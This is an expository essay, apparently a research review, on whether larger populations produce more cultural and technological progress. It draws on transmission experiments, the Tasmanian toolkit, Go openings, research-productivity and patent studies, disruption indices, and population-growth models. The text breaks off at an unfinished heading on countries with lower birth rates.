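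Henrich assumes that everyone learns from the most skilled person, and defends this as a cautious assumption for explaining how skills disappear. If a skill declines even then, it should decline faster when people choose their teachers badly. Vaesen accepts this argument for the loss of skills, but not for Powell's attempt to explain the growth of culture. However, the argument supports only Henrich's claim that skills decline, not his claim that isolation is the cause. If people choose teachers at random, a hard skill declines in a large population too.

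How people in small societies learn is uncertain. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that children in such societies learn mostly from their parents, and that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied its best members. Henrich cites some studies in which parents account for 70% to 80% of the transmission of craft skills, and others in which they explain about 5% of the differences between adults. Villagers in Fiji do prefer to learn about fishing, yams and medicinal plants from successful people. Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model does not allow for a population making up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising more, which they say could happen.

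### Experiments with more people to copy

In four experiments, researchers varied how many people each learner could copy. Learners could always see how well others had done, but in only two of the experiments could they study the best work and ignore the rest. The table follows the descriptions in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), which reports the fourth experiment. Maxime Derex, Michael Muthukrishna, and Christine Caldwell with Ailsa Millen led the other three.

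| Experiment | Task | Could learners study only the best? | Effect of more people to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derex, 2013 | Virtual fishing nets and arrowheads | Yes | Better performance |
| Muthukrishna, 2014 | Image editing and knots | Yes | Groups kept more of their skill |
| Caldwell and Millen, 2010 | Paper planes | No | No gain |
| Fay and colleagues, 2019 | Paper planes | No | Less improvement |

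In Muthukrishna's experiment, learners saw the scores of five people. When they could choose whose work to look at, they overwhelmingly looked at one person's. This is close to Henrich's model, except that the experimenters told learners who was best, which an apprentice in a village would have to find out.

Fay and colleagues gave 543 students at the University of Western Australia five minutes each to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Every student threw their plane three times from a chair. The next generation of students studied the plane for 90 seconds, with its longest flight written beside it, before folding their own. Each chain ran for eight generations and passed on one, two or four planes per generation. Another 31 students worked alone and each built eight planes in a row.

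In the first generation, the best plane flew further in larger groups, as chance alone would predict. Flight distances also varied more in groups of four than in groups of two. The larger groups therefore had better planes to copy and more variety to combine, but they failed to build on them:

| Planes each student studied | Change in flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|
| Their own previous plane | +1.38 m |
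| One other person's | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's | −0.23 m |

Students in every arrangement made planes that looked more like the successful ones they had seen than the unsuccessful ones, so they recognised good designs. But Fay and colleagues suggest that the students could not remember the details of several planes at once. They report as evidence that new planes looked less like the old ones when there were more planes to study.

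That evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers compared 1,449 pairs of photographs, exactly the number needed to compare every new plane with every plane its maker had studied. Someone who copied one of four planes perfectly would still have made a plane unlike the other three. Average similarity would therefore fall as the number of planes studied rose, even if nobody forgot anything. The memory explanation may be right, but testing it requires comparing each new plane with the one its maker was trying to copy. The sample was also small, with only eight chains with two planes and eight with four.

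Other experiments suggest that learning from one person at a time can help. Fay and colleagues describe studies in which people invented ways of communicating while meeting in pairs. Larger populations developed systems that were more effective and easier for newcomers to learn than smaller populations did. Each person had to judge only one partner's signs at a time, but over several meetings a good sign could spread to everyone. In another experiment, population size had no effect on the complexity of folk tales.

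### One person with more time

Someone who works alone for longer can also improve on their own earlier work. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, compared the two using the computer game in which players combine items to build totem poles. Their 570 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison played in one of these arrangements:

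- **Groups** of two or four played together for 25 minutes and could look at each other's discoveries at any time.
- **Chains** had four players, who each played for 25 minutes and received a record of the previous player's discoveries.
- **Individuals** played alone, either for 50 minutes at once or for four 25-minute sessions on separate days.

Scores rose with group size and, in chains, from one generation to the next. But the average chance that a player's combination was new to the group fell from 0.45 in pairs to 0.34 in groups of four, partly because members were working on the same problems at the same time. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, a group of four tries only about 1.5 times as many new combinations as a pair. Players in groups of four also looked at other players' records far more often, which left less time for experiments.

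Four people who play for 25 minutes each use 100 minutes of learning time, the same as one person who plays four sessions. When total learning time was equal, individuals did best, scoring 285 points more on average than the last players in the chains (95% confidence interval 147 to 423). Groups of four did about as well as chains.

Practice explains much of the difference. At the start of each session, players had to rebuild the items they already knew how to make. By the fourth session, this took individuals 3.2 minutes, while the fourth player in a chain needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild a shorter list. Individuals could also remember which combinations had failed, whereas the records listed only successes. Breaks also helped. People who played for 50 minutes without one tried fewer combinations in the second half and did no better than pairs with the same total learning time.

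In Derex and colleagues' experiment, groups of four achieved more than one person in the same period, but less per hour of work. These results favour one experienced person over four beginners for someone who pays by the hour. But the groups reached their scores in 25 minutes, and a society cannot replace four people with one who lives four times as long. The researchers therefore argue that holding total time equal is not always the right comparison.

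### Did Tasmania lose its hardest skills?

Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania, one of the regions Kremer compared. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia. Henrich starts from an estimate that 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women did different work, which leaves about 1,000 people who might learn any particular skill. Before the separation, Tasmanians could also learn from people on the mainland.

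When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer, which fits the prediction that a population can lose hard skills while easier ones improve.

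Some archaeologists explain the Tasmanians' small toolkit as a sensible response to a cold coast with plenty of seals. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and ate similar food. Yet they had bows, bone-tipped arrows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and canoes. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger populations to the north.

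Vaesen and colleagues accept that Tasmanians stopped making bone points, but say bone points are the only tool they are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were probably harder. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

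The two sides also disagree about how hard these skills were. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull. Henrich also thinks Tasmanians had used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing. If so, they lost the skill of tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone.

Fishing is another disputed example. Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich accepts that Tasmanians may never have fished, and says that never starting would be just as puzzling as giving it up.

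Tasmania therefore provides only one undisputed example of a loss, and that loss might have had some other cause. The small toolkit is better evidence that isolated populations acquire fewer tools, which can happen without any loss of skills. In a comparison of 23 groups of hunter-gatherers, the Tasmanians tied for the simplest tools for getting food with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland.

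A clearer loss occurred in the Torres Islands in the Pacific. People must have reached the islands in seagoing canoes, but when the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the islanders in 1912, they had only flimsy bamboo craft, too weak for fishing, even though they had the materials to build canoes. Rivers had too little detail to show why they lost the skill, but useful technology can evidently disappear from a small population that still needs it.

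### Toolkits and population size

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten farming and fishing societies in Oceania, so their evidence doesn't rely on a single island. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average.

In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues extended the test to 40 farming and herding societies around the world. They counted all the tools each society used to obtain, process or store food, and the parts of those tools. The logarithm of population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. The relationship held after they adjusted for rainfall and temperature, which they used to estimate the risk that food would run short.

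An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, also led by Mark Collard, found the opposite, that risk predicted their toolkits and population did not. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that several surveys of hunter-gatherers agree. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two of these, Kline and Boyd's study and the one of farmers and herders, supported an effect of population.

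Counting studies in this way makes the evidence against population size look stronger than it is. With 20 societies, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more often than not. The difference between farmers and hunter-gatherers may still be real. To explain it, Collard and colleagues suggest that hunter-gatherers depend more on the environment, that they share information more freely, or that population matters only above a certain size. The largest hunter-gatherer group had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming societies were much bigger. But a threshold that high would be hard to reconcile with Vaesen's simulations, in which growth beyond 250 people made little difference.

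Even a strong correlation would not show that more people led to better tools. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can spend years on one complex skill. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive studies adjusted for this. Specialisation could produce complex tools even though it reduces the number of people who learn each skill, which should lead to simpler tools in Henrich's model.

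Causation can also run the other way, because better technology supports more people, as in Kremer's model and a simulation by Creanza and colleagues. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* criticises models that hold population constant even though innovations such as agriculture and medicine can change it. If both effects operate, comparing societies at one moment cannot show how much of the correlation comes from each.

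Finally, a census may not match the effective population, since people can learn from their trading partners. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, mentions small populations that maintain highly complex technology as evidence against Henrich's model. Such cases count against it only if the populations were also isolated.

### Four centuries of Go openings

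Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 to see how the variety of openings had changed. Skilled players usually review their games together, so a record of who played whom also shows who could learn from whom.

Beheim classified each game by its first two moves. Players used 256 different combinations, but eight accounted for 90% of games. Beheim measured diversity as the number of equally popular openings that would give the same variety, which was about 11 for the whole collection. Drawing 100 games at a time from each period prevented recent decades from looking more diverse just because more records survive.

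The diversity of openings first rose with the number of players and then fell. After the Second World War, it peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as today. The periods with the most players had the least diverse openings on record. Over the same decades, many small communities of players gave way to a few large ones, so a popular opening can now spread quickly to nearly everyone. The decline in diversity therefore fits the experiments in which partly separate subgroups preserved more options.

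But one period in the early twentieth century had only 197 players and exceptionally diverse openings, which does not fit a simple rise and fall. Many other things also changed as the number of players grew. In the early 1950s, it became standard to give the second player extra points to offset the first player's advantage, which changed how both sides had to play. Online play, game databases and AI programs followed. The records therefore cannot show how diverse openings would have been with the same technology and half as many players.

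Less variety does not imply worse play, since players may have tried many openings and kept the good ones. Some AI programs that learned Go without studying human games came to favour openings similar to those that people had already settled on. This suggests that the players had recognised good openings, although it does not prove that everything they abandoned was bad. Players can also vary their later moves more while their first two moves become more alike. During the early internet years, players developed many new continuations of one popular opening even as the overall variety of openings declined.

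Sometimes Go players dropped a move because of who had criticised it. One reply in a standard opening became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it inferior to the alternatives, and it soon vanished from professional play.

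## Does each added researcher find less?

Thousands of Go players have studied the standard openings, so a newcomer has less left to discover. Players who study the same opening in the same month may also find the same move. The idea production function has separate parameters for these problems, β for the first and λ for the second.

Crowding (λ below 1) affects only people who work at the same time, while a larger stock of ideas (with β above 0) slows even someone who works alone. Suppose 100 researchers raise productivity by 2% a year:

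| Situation | Growth with 100 researchers | Growth with 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No crowding (λ = 1) | 2% | 4% |
| Crowding (λ = 0.75) | 2% | 3.4% |
| No crowding, but the stock of ideas has doubled (β = 3) | 0.25% | 0.5% |

In the last row, each researcher achieves an eighth of what they would have achieved before, but the second hundred researchers still add as much as the first hundred. A fall in output per researcher over the decades is therefore not evidence that there are too many researchers. It may mean that a society needs more of them to keep growing at the same rate.

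### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

The best-known evidence that research productivity has fallen comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research is meant to improve, divided by the number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of male graduates. Less talented researchers therefore add less to the estimate, because they tend to earn less.

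Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues counted research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment suppliers. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its original level. With other ways of counting the spending, productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 352. The largest declines come from counting only Intel, or only Intel and AMD, and are a poor guide to the industry because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

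These figures measure percentage growth. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about 3 million, so a researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Research productivity also fell on seven of eight measures of crop yields. Ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s,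 then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

Computer chips have the lowest β of any case with a positive estimate, at 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only 13%, but density doubled more than twenty times. One doubling of the whole economy's productivity would lower research productivity by about 90%.

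### More patents for each research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, but growth also depends on whether people use what researchers invent. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers never buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and the method would show a fall in research productivity.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separated the two steps by counting US patents and linking them to census records of private firms from 1977 onwards. By the 2010s, firms were obtaining about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending as in the late 1970s, but the ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market. Studies that rely on listed companies may therefore mislead, especially since those companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%.

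Patents also became more responsive to research spending within each firm. Fort and colleagues estimate that the elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the mid-2010s, so a firm that doubled its research spending would get 20% more patents in the first period and 39% more in the second.

They then found that when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The part of firms' growth that patents, size and age did not explain declined steadily after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that growth may be held back by changes in market structure, or because firms benefit less from each other's ideas.

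After allowing for changes in research spending, they found that the number of patents per firm fell significantly over the period. But they found such a decline in only two of 18 comparisons, which used different measures of patents and research.

### Do patents measure ideas?

Patent counts leave out inventions that firms keep secret, and they give a trivial change the same weight as a new kind of engine. To allow for differences in quality, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, which are worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell, but ended above their starting level. A new field can therefore produce a burst of ideas even after ideas in older fields have become harder to find.

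The two studies also define an idea differently. Bloom and colleagues define it as an improvement of a given percentage, so constant growth means a constant number of ideas. If patents triple while growth stays the same, either each patent contributes less or something else is slowing growth. The steady link between a firm's patents and its growth favours the second explanation but does not prove it, because a patent can also raise a firm's sales per worker by letting it charge more or take customers from rivals, with less benefit to the economy as a whole.

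Asterisk reports that an earlier version of Fort's study found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. The decline could mean that inventions have become less useful or that markets reward them less.

Both studies can therefore be right. Researchers may be producing more inventions per dollar even though each percentage point of economic growth takes more research. Neither study shows that additional researchers contribute nothing.

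### What is known about λ

Economists have not agreed on a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues assume that it is 1 and check their results with 0.75. The estimated fall in US research productivity is 5.3% a year with the first value and 4.1% with the second. They note that Kremer considered values above 1, since researchers can help one another.

Data on steady growth cannot settle the question. For growth to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of the stock of ideas. For computer chips:

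λ × 6.8% = β × 35%

A λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 fits this equation exactly as well as a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.15. If ideas were not becoming harder to find, λ would have to be 0 to explain the same figures, which would mean that extra researchers added nothing.

The uncertainty matters little for forecasts of long-run growth, which depend on the ratio of λ to β, but it matters a great deal to a government considering doubling the number of researchers this year, because the immediate gain depends on λ alone.

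The elasticity of 0.48 describes one firm that spends more while the others stay the same, so it is not an estimate of λ. If twice as many firms each did the same amount of research, they might produce twice as many patents. Or they might race for the same inventions, so that some of one firm's patents came at the expense of another's. In the totem-pole game, the groups of four tried about 1.5 times as many new combinations as the pairs, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6 for that task.

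How fast research expands probably matters too. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication and a greater shortage of talent if research doubles within a year than if it grows gradually. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls temporarily as more people choose research over production.

Growth economists can include automated research by adding machines to the same equation. In *How I Work and Other Random Points*, a set of lecture slides by Jones (2023), machines do a share *a* of research tasks and people do the rest. Better ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, and long-run growth becomes *n* / (*β* − *a*), where *n* is population growth. With *n* at 1% and *β* at 3, automating half the tasks raises long-run growth from 0.33% to 0.4% a year. If *β* were below 1, the long-run growth rate would rise without limit as *a* approached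 *β*.

### When a field publishes too much to read

In a crowded field, each researcher's work can also be harder to notice. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover 20% of a field that publishes 1,000 a year, but only 0.4% of one that publishes 50,000. If readers then rely on citations to choose papers, already famous papers get even more attention.

Johan Chu and James Evans report in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that new papers in large fields seldom become highly cited, and that those that do don't get there by gradually accumulating attention. New papers also become less likely to displace existing work. They conclude that large fields may be stuck with established ideas.

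This would be a failure to choose among ideas, not to produce them. A field could contain more good papers than ever while its members kept citing the same old ones. But Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out the passage of time as the cause. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. In that case, growth would not have caused the concentration of citations on a few papers.

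### Small teams and large teams

The size of research teams may matter as well as the size of fields. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed the work of more than 50 million teams in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), a study that *Nature* published in 2019. They reported that small teams tend to introduce new ideas and problems, while large teams tend to develop existing ones.

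They measured this with the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced for patents. The index uses later citations to estimate whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- **F** is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- **B** is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
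- **R** is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, the index is 0.4, which suggests that readers no longer need the earlier work. Swapping the values of F and B changes the index to −0.4, which suggests that the paper develops that work.

If a database records no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the index's maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that such records explain a widely reported fall in disruption since the mid-twentieth century. When they removed these records, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. In random samples of papers and patents recorded as having no references, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have some.

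*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the decline in disruptiveness is real. It lists a study by Bowen and others that measures disruptive potential from the wording of patents, so missing references cannot explain the result. The study found that the disruptive potential of the average US patent had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

### Does the length of the reference list explain the result?

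Huang and Xie (2026) object to the finding about teams for a different reason. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, they argue that large teams score badly because they cite more. A longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which raises B and R and lowers the index. When Huang and Xie shuffled citations at random, which removed any information about disruption, the index still fell with longer lists, by about 85% as much as in the real data.

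Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from team papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. In the altered data, larger teams were more disruptive. But deleting references raises the index, and only the team papers lost any. A paper that builds on one famous study will look disruptive if the deletion removes that study.

Their own figures also complicate the explanation. In the 1980s, solo papers averaged 24.7 references and papers by ten or more authors averaged 22.3. The length of the reference list could still explain part of the result, because solo papers more often have very short lists, which tend to produce high scores.

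Huang and Xie also propose a new measure, which calculates the index against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It distinguishes prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the original index does.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new measure counts development as disruption. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. At most 100 papers can cite both, so at least 900 cite the paper but not that reference, and the score against that reference is at least 0.8. Most reference lists include many little-cited works, which raise the paper's average score. One Nobel-winning paper extended an earlier discovery about ultracold gases from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new measure.

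This reply is persuasive, and it suggests that the new measure identifies prizewinning papers so well because they are cited far more than most of their references. Papers by large teams also tend to be cited more, so they could score higher on the new measure for that reason alone.

Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with the same number of references, which is a cleaner test than deleting references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but does not show that they produce fewer breakthroughs.

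Huang and Xie point out that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers. That average may not describe a typical prizewinner, since a single paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average for the 468 they studied by about two. None of these comparisons shows whether ten scientists would achieve more in one team or in several, because they measure disruption per paper, not per person.

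### Collaborating at a distance

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), Lin, Frey and Wu examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, in every field and period and at every team size. This was so even though more researchers can now work with people in other cities, which should give them more ideas to combine.

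Members of remote teams mostly shared technical tasks late in a project. They were less likely to come up with ideas or design research together, work that often depends on knowledge that is hard to write down. But scientists may choose distant partners because they need help with a technical task, in which case distance would not be the cause. If distance is the cause, connecting researchers in different cities will help them carry out projects more than it helps them think of new ones.

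## Does a larger population make people better off?

More researchers usually produce more ideas each year, even if each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. But in a larger population, more people also live through each year, including the years before a discovery. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, argues that these two effects can cancel exactly. A larger population would then bring ideas sooner without making anyone better off.

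Kuruc, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, starts from Phelps's remark that he would not halve the past population for fear of losing Mozart. If every birth has the same small chance of producing a Mozart, halving the population doubles the average wait for one. But only half as many people live in each year of the wait, so on average the same number of people live before Mozart either way.

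### Counting lives instead of years

To derive the result, Kuruc takes the idea production function with λ = 1 (no crowding). The share of people who do research and their productivity stay constant, and a single number, θ (theta), combines the two:

growth rate of A = θ × N × A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by β × A^β turns the left-hand side into the amount by which A^β rises each year:

yearly rise in A^β = β × θ × N

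A person-year is one person living for one year, so N people live N person-years each year. Each person-year therefore adds the same amount, βθ, to A^β, however many other people are alive at the time. If A₀ is the starting stock of ideas, then after i person-years:

A = (A₀^β + βθi)^(1/β)

This formula includes neither the date nor the size of the population. Suppose β is 3 and 8 billion people raise the stock of ideas by 1% in the first year. If the population stays constant, the stock doubles after about 233 years, or 1.87 trillion person-years. With 16 billion people, it doubles in half the time but after the same number of person-years.

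Kuruc also gives an example in which many lives overlap. In the example, only 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and an important invention takes a trillion person-years of effort. The people could live in two successive centuries or all in the same century.

| | Two successive centuries | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at a time | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Wait for the invention | 100 years | 50 years |
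| Person-years without it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Person-years with it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| People who never have it | 10 billion | None |
| People who have it all their lives | 10 billion | None |

When everyone lives at once, each person has the invention for half their life. Compared with the other history, half the people gain 50 years with the invention and the other half lose 50. Someone who cares about equality might prefer this history, but the total benefit is the same.

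People alive today have a selfish reason to want a large next generation, because it would make more discoveries while they are still alive. Spears and Geruso's argument that a more populous world is more prosperous also holds when comparing the same year in two possible worlds, one with more people than the other. Kuruc accepts that the larger population would be richer in that year, but compares people who have the same place in the order of all human births.

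In Kuruc's model, inventions earn more in a bigger market because they have more customers, but producing existing goods also becomes more profitable, so the share of people in research does not rise. Some other models do predict a larger share of researchers when the population is growing, because an invention will have more customers in future than it has now. That effect depends on how fast the population grows and disappears once the population is stable, whatever its size.

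### What breaks the tie

If λ is not 1, each person-year in a constant population adds βθN^(λ−1) to A^β. With λ = 0.75, doubling the population cuts each person-year's contribution by 16%, so a person at a given point in the order of lives has worse technology than they would have had in a smaller population. With λ = 1.25, doubling the population raises each contribution by 19% through collaboration, and the larger population is better for everyone.

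Economists more often assume that λ is below 1 than above it, but the evidence for this is weak. Kuruc also doubts that one value can hold for every population size. If λ were below 1 at every size, people would discover most by living as far apart in time as possible. More plausibly, collaboration matters most in small populations and duplication matters most in large ones.

The tie also breaks in favor of the larger population if people forget ideas or stop using them. Suppose 0.3% of the stock of ideas disappears each year. A population of 10 billion reaches its trillionth person-year after 100 years, and in the simplest version of the model (β = 0) its technology is by then 26% worse than it would have been without the losses. A population of 20 billion reaches the same point after 50 years, and its technology is 14% worse. Larger populations have a further advantage if heavily used ideas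 are harder to forget, which resembles Henrich's argument that skills survive better when there are more learners.

Kuruc modelled duplicated research and the loss of knowledge together. With λ at 0.75 and knowledge lost at 0.1% a year, faster population growth left people with worse technology, because the loss was too small to offset the effect of duplicated research. With a loss of 0.3% a year, faster growth left them with better technology. Nobody has measured the rate of loss well enough to tell which case applies.

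Other processes also run at a fixed speed per year. *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024), an earlier version of the paper, mentions ecosystems that recover at their own pace. If twice as many people are alive each year, each has half as much recovery to draw on. Fixed yearly costs have the opposite effect, because each person's share is smaller in a larger population.

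### How many people will ever live

The comparison so far assumes that the same number of people live in both histories. If an asteroid will instead end human history on a certain date, a larger population means that more people live before then. The extra people come last and have the best technology, so they raise the average quality of life, even though nobody who would have lived anyway is better off.

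Kuruc works out what a larger population would do under several assumptions about how humanity ends. If λ is 1 and no knowledge disappears, the results are:

| Cause of extinction | Number of people who ever live | Average standard of living |
|---|---|---|
| A natural event, such as an asteroid | Higher | Higher |
| A dangerous technology that people eventually invent | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A risk that every person-year adds to, such as a rogue individual | Unchanged | Unchanged |
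| A risk that better technology reduces | Higher | Higher |
| A risk that rises with the number of people alive | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Birth rates that stay too low | Higher | Higher |

In the second case, a larger population reaches the dangerous invention sooner, but after the same number of lives. If λ is 1.25, however, doubling the population more than doubles the speed of invention, and people live 16% fewer person-years before human history ends. Collaboration otherwise favours a large population, but here it shortens human history.

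The fifth case depends on how much crowding raises the risk of extinction. With 10 billion people and a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the expected total is 10 trillion future person-years. If doubling the population raises the yearly risk to 0.15%, the total rises to 13.3 trillion. If it raises the risk to 0.25%, the total falls to 8 trillion. On this measure, environmental damage is a reason for a smaller population only if risk rises faster than population.

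Most forecasters think people are far more dangerous to humanity than asteroids are. In a large forecasting exercise that Kuruc cites, people with a strong record of accuracy put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while specialists put it at 6%. Both groups put the risk from natural causes at about 0.004%. These estimates favour the second and third cases, in which population size makes no difference. But Kuruc also gives some weight to the cases in which more people live, and concludes that a larger population probably raises both total and average wellbeing over all of history.

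That conclusion counts additional lives as a benefit, so it gives people who care only about those who will exist anyway no reason to prefer a larger population. But anyone who prefers good things to happen sooner does have a reason, even if the same lives are lived either way.

The argument also changes how to interpret Jones's Empty Planet result. In that model, growth ends only as the population disappears, so Kuruc suggests that people worried about this outcome should worry less about stagnation and more about extinction.

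### Ideas against natural resources

In a larger population, each person also has a smaller share of the world's land, minerals and forests. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh this disadvantage against the benefit of more ideas. They suppose that the world's population peaks, declines and eventually settles at a constant size, and ask whether people would be richer if that size were slightly larger.

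In their model, a share δ (delta) of the stock of ideas disappears each year. The stock stops growing when people lose ideas as fast as they find new ones:

long-run A = (α × N^λ / δ)^(1/β)

A population that is 1% larger therefore has a stock of ideas about λ/β percent larger. This is compatible with Kuruc's neutrality result because that result assumes no ideas disappear. Once the stock stops changing, everyone who lives afterwards has the same technology, regardless of how many people lived before them.

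Reaching that point could take a very long time. As the stock approaches its long-run level, the gap closes at a rate of about β × δ a year. If β is 3 and δ is 0.1%, halving the remaining gap takes about 230 years.

To estimate the cost, Eden and Kuruc use the share of the world's income that goes to the owners of natural resources. If resources earn 3% of income, adding 1% more people and capital but no more resources raises output by 0.97%, so output per person falls by 0.03%. Subtracting this from the benefit of more ideas gives:

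effect of 1% more people on income per person ≈ λ/β − resource share

Eden and Kuruc set λ/β at about 0.3, within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that they draw from Bloom and colleagues' work. They put the resource share at about 0.03, following the World Bank's classification, which counts minerals, fuels, timber, crop land and pasture as resources. The difference is 0.27, so a stable population 10% larger would be about 2.6% richer per person.

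The result depends on the economy being industrial. If land earned a third of all income, as in the earlier example explaining Kremer's model, the loss from sharing land among more people would slightly exceed the gain from more ideas.

For the result to reverse today, the resource share would have to rise about tenfold. It has stayed below 5% for half a century with no clear trend, although the world's population doubled in that time. Halving the use of natural resources relative to labour and capital would raise the share to 30% only if resources were very hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. At that value, a 10% rise in the relative price of resources would reduce their relative use by only about 2%. The stable share since 1970 suggests that the long-run elasticity is closer to 1.

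Eden and Kuruc also considered whether a larger population might damage the resources themselves, for instance by building on farmland. Each 1% increase in population would have to destroy nearly 10% of the available resources to cancel the benefit. They think this unlikely unless an ecosystem is close to a tipping point.

But market income doesn't capture everything nature provides. Nobody collects rent for a stable climate, so the 3% excludes its value. Eden and Kuruc leave climate change out of their main model because emissions per person must eventually fall almost to zero whatever the population is. They cite a study in which a change in fertility large enough to nearly double the population by 2200 raised global temperatures only from 4.17°C to 4.22°C above the baseline. The population changed too slowly to have much effect on emissions before the world stopped using fossil fuels.

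They also assume that people will learn to use renewable resources sustainably at any population size. A small population does not guarantee this. Eden and Kuruc point out that early hunters probably wiped out over half of the large mammals outside Africa, although the hunters were few. But if a larger population makes overuse more likely, the calculation overstates the benefit of more people.

### Countries with lower birth rates

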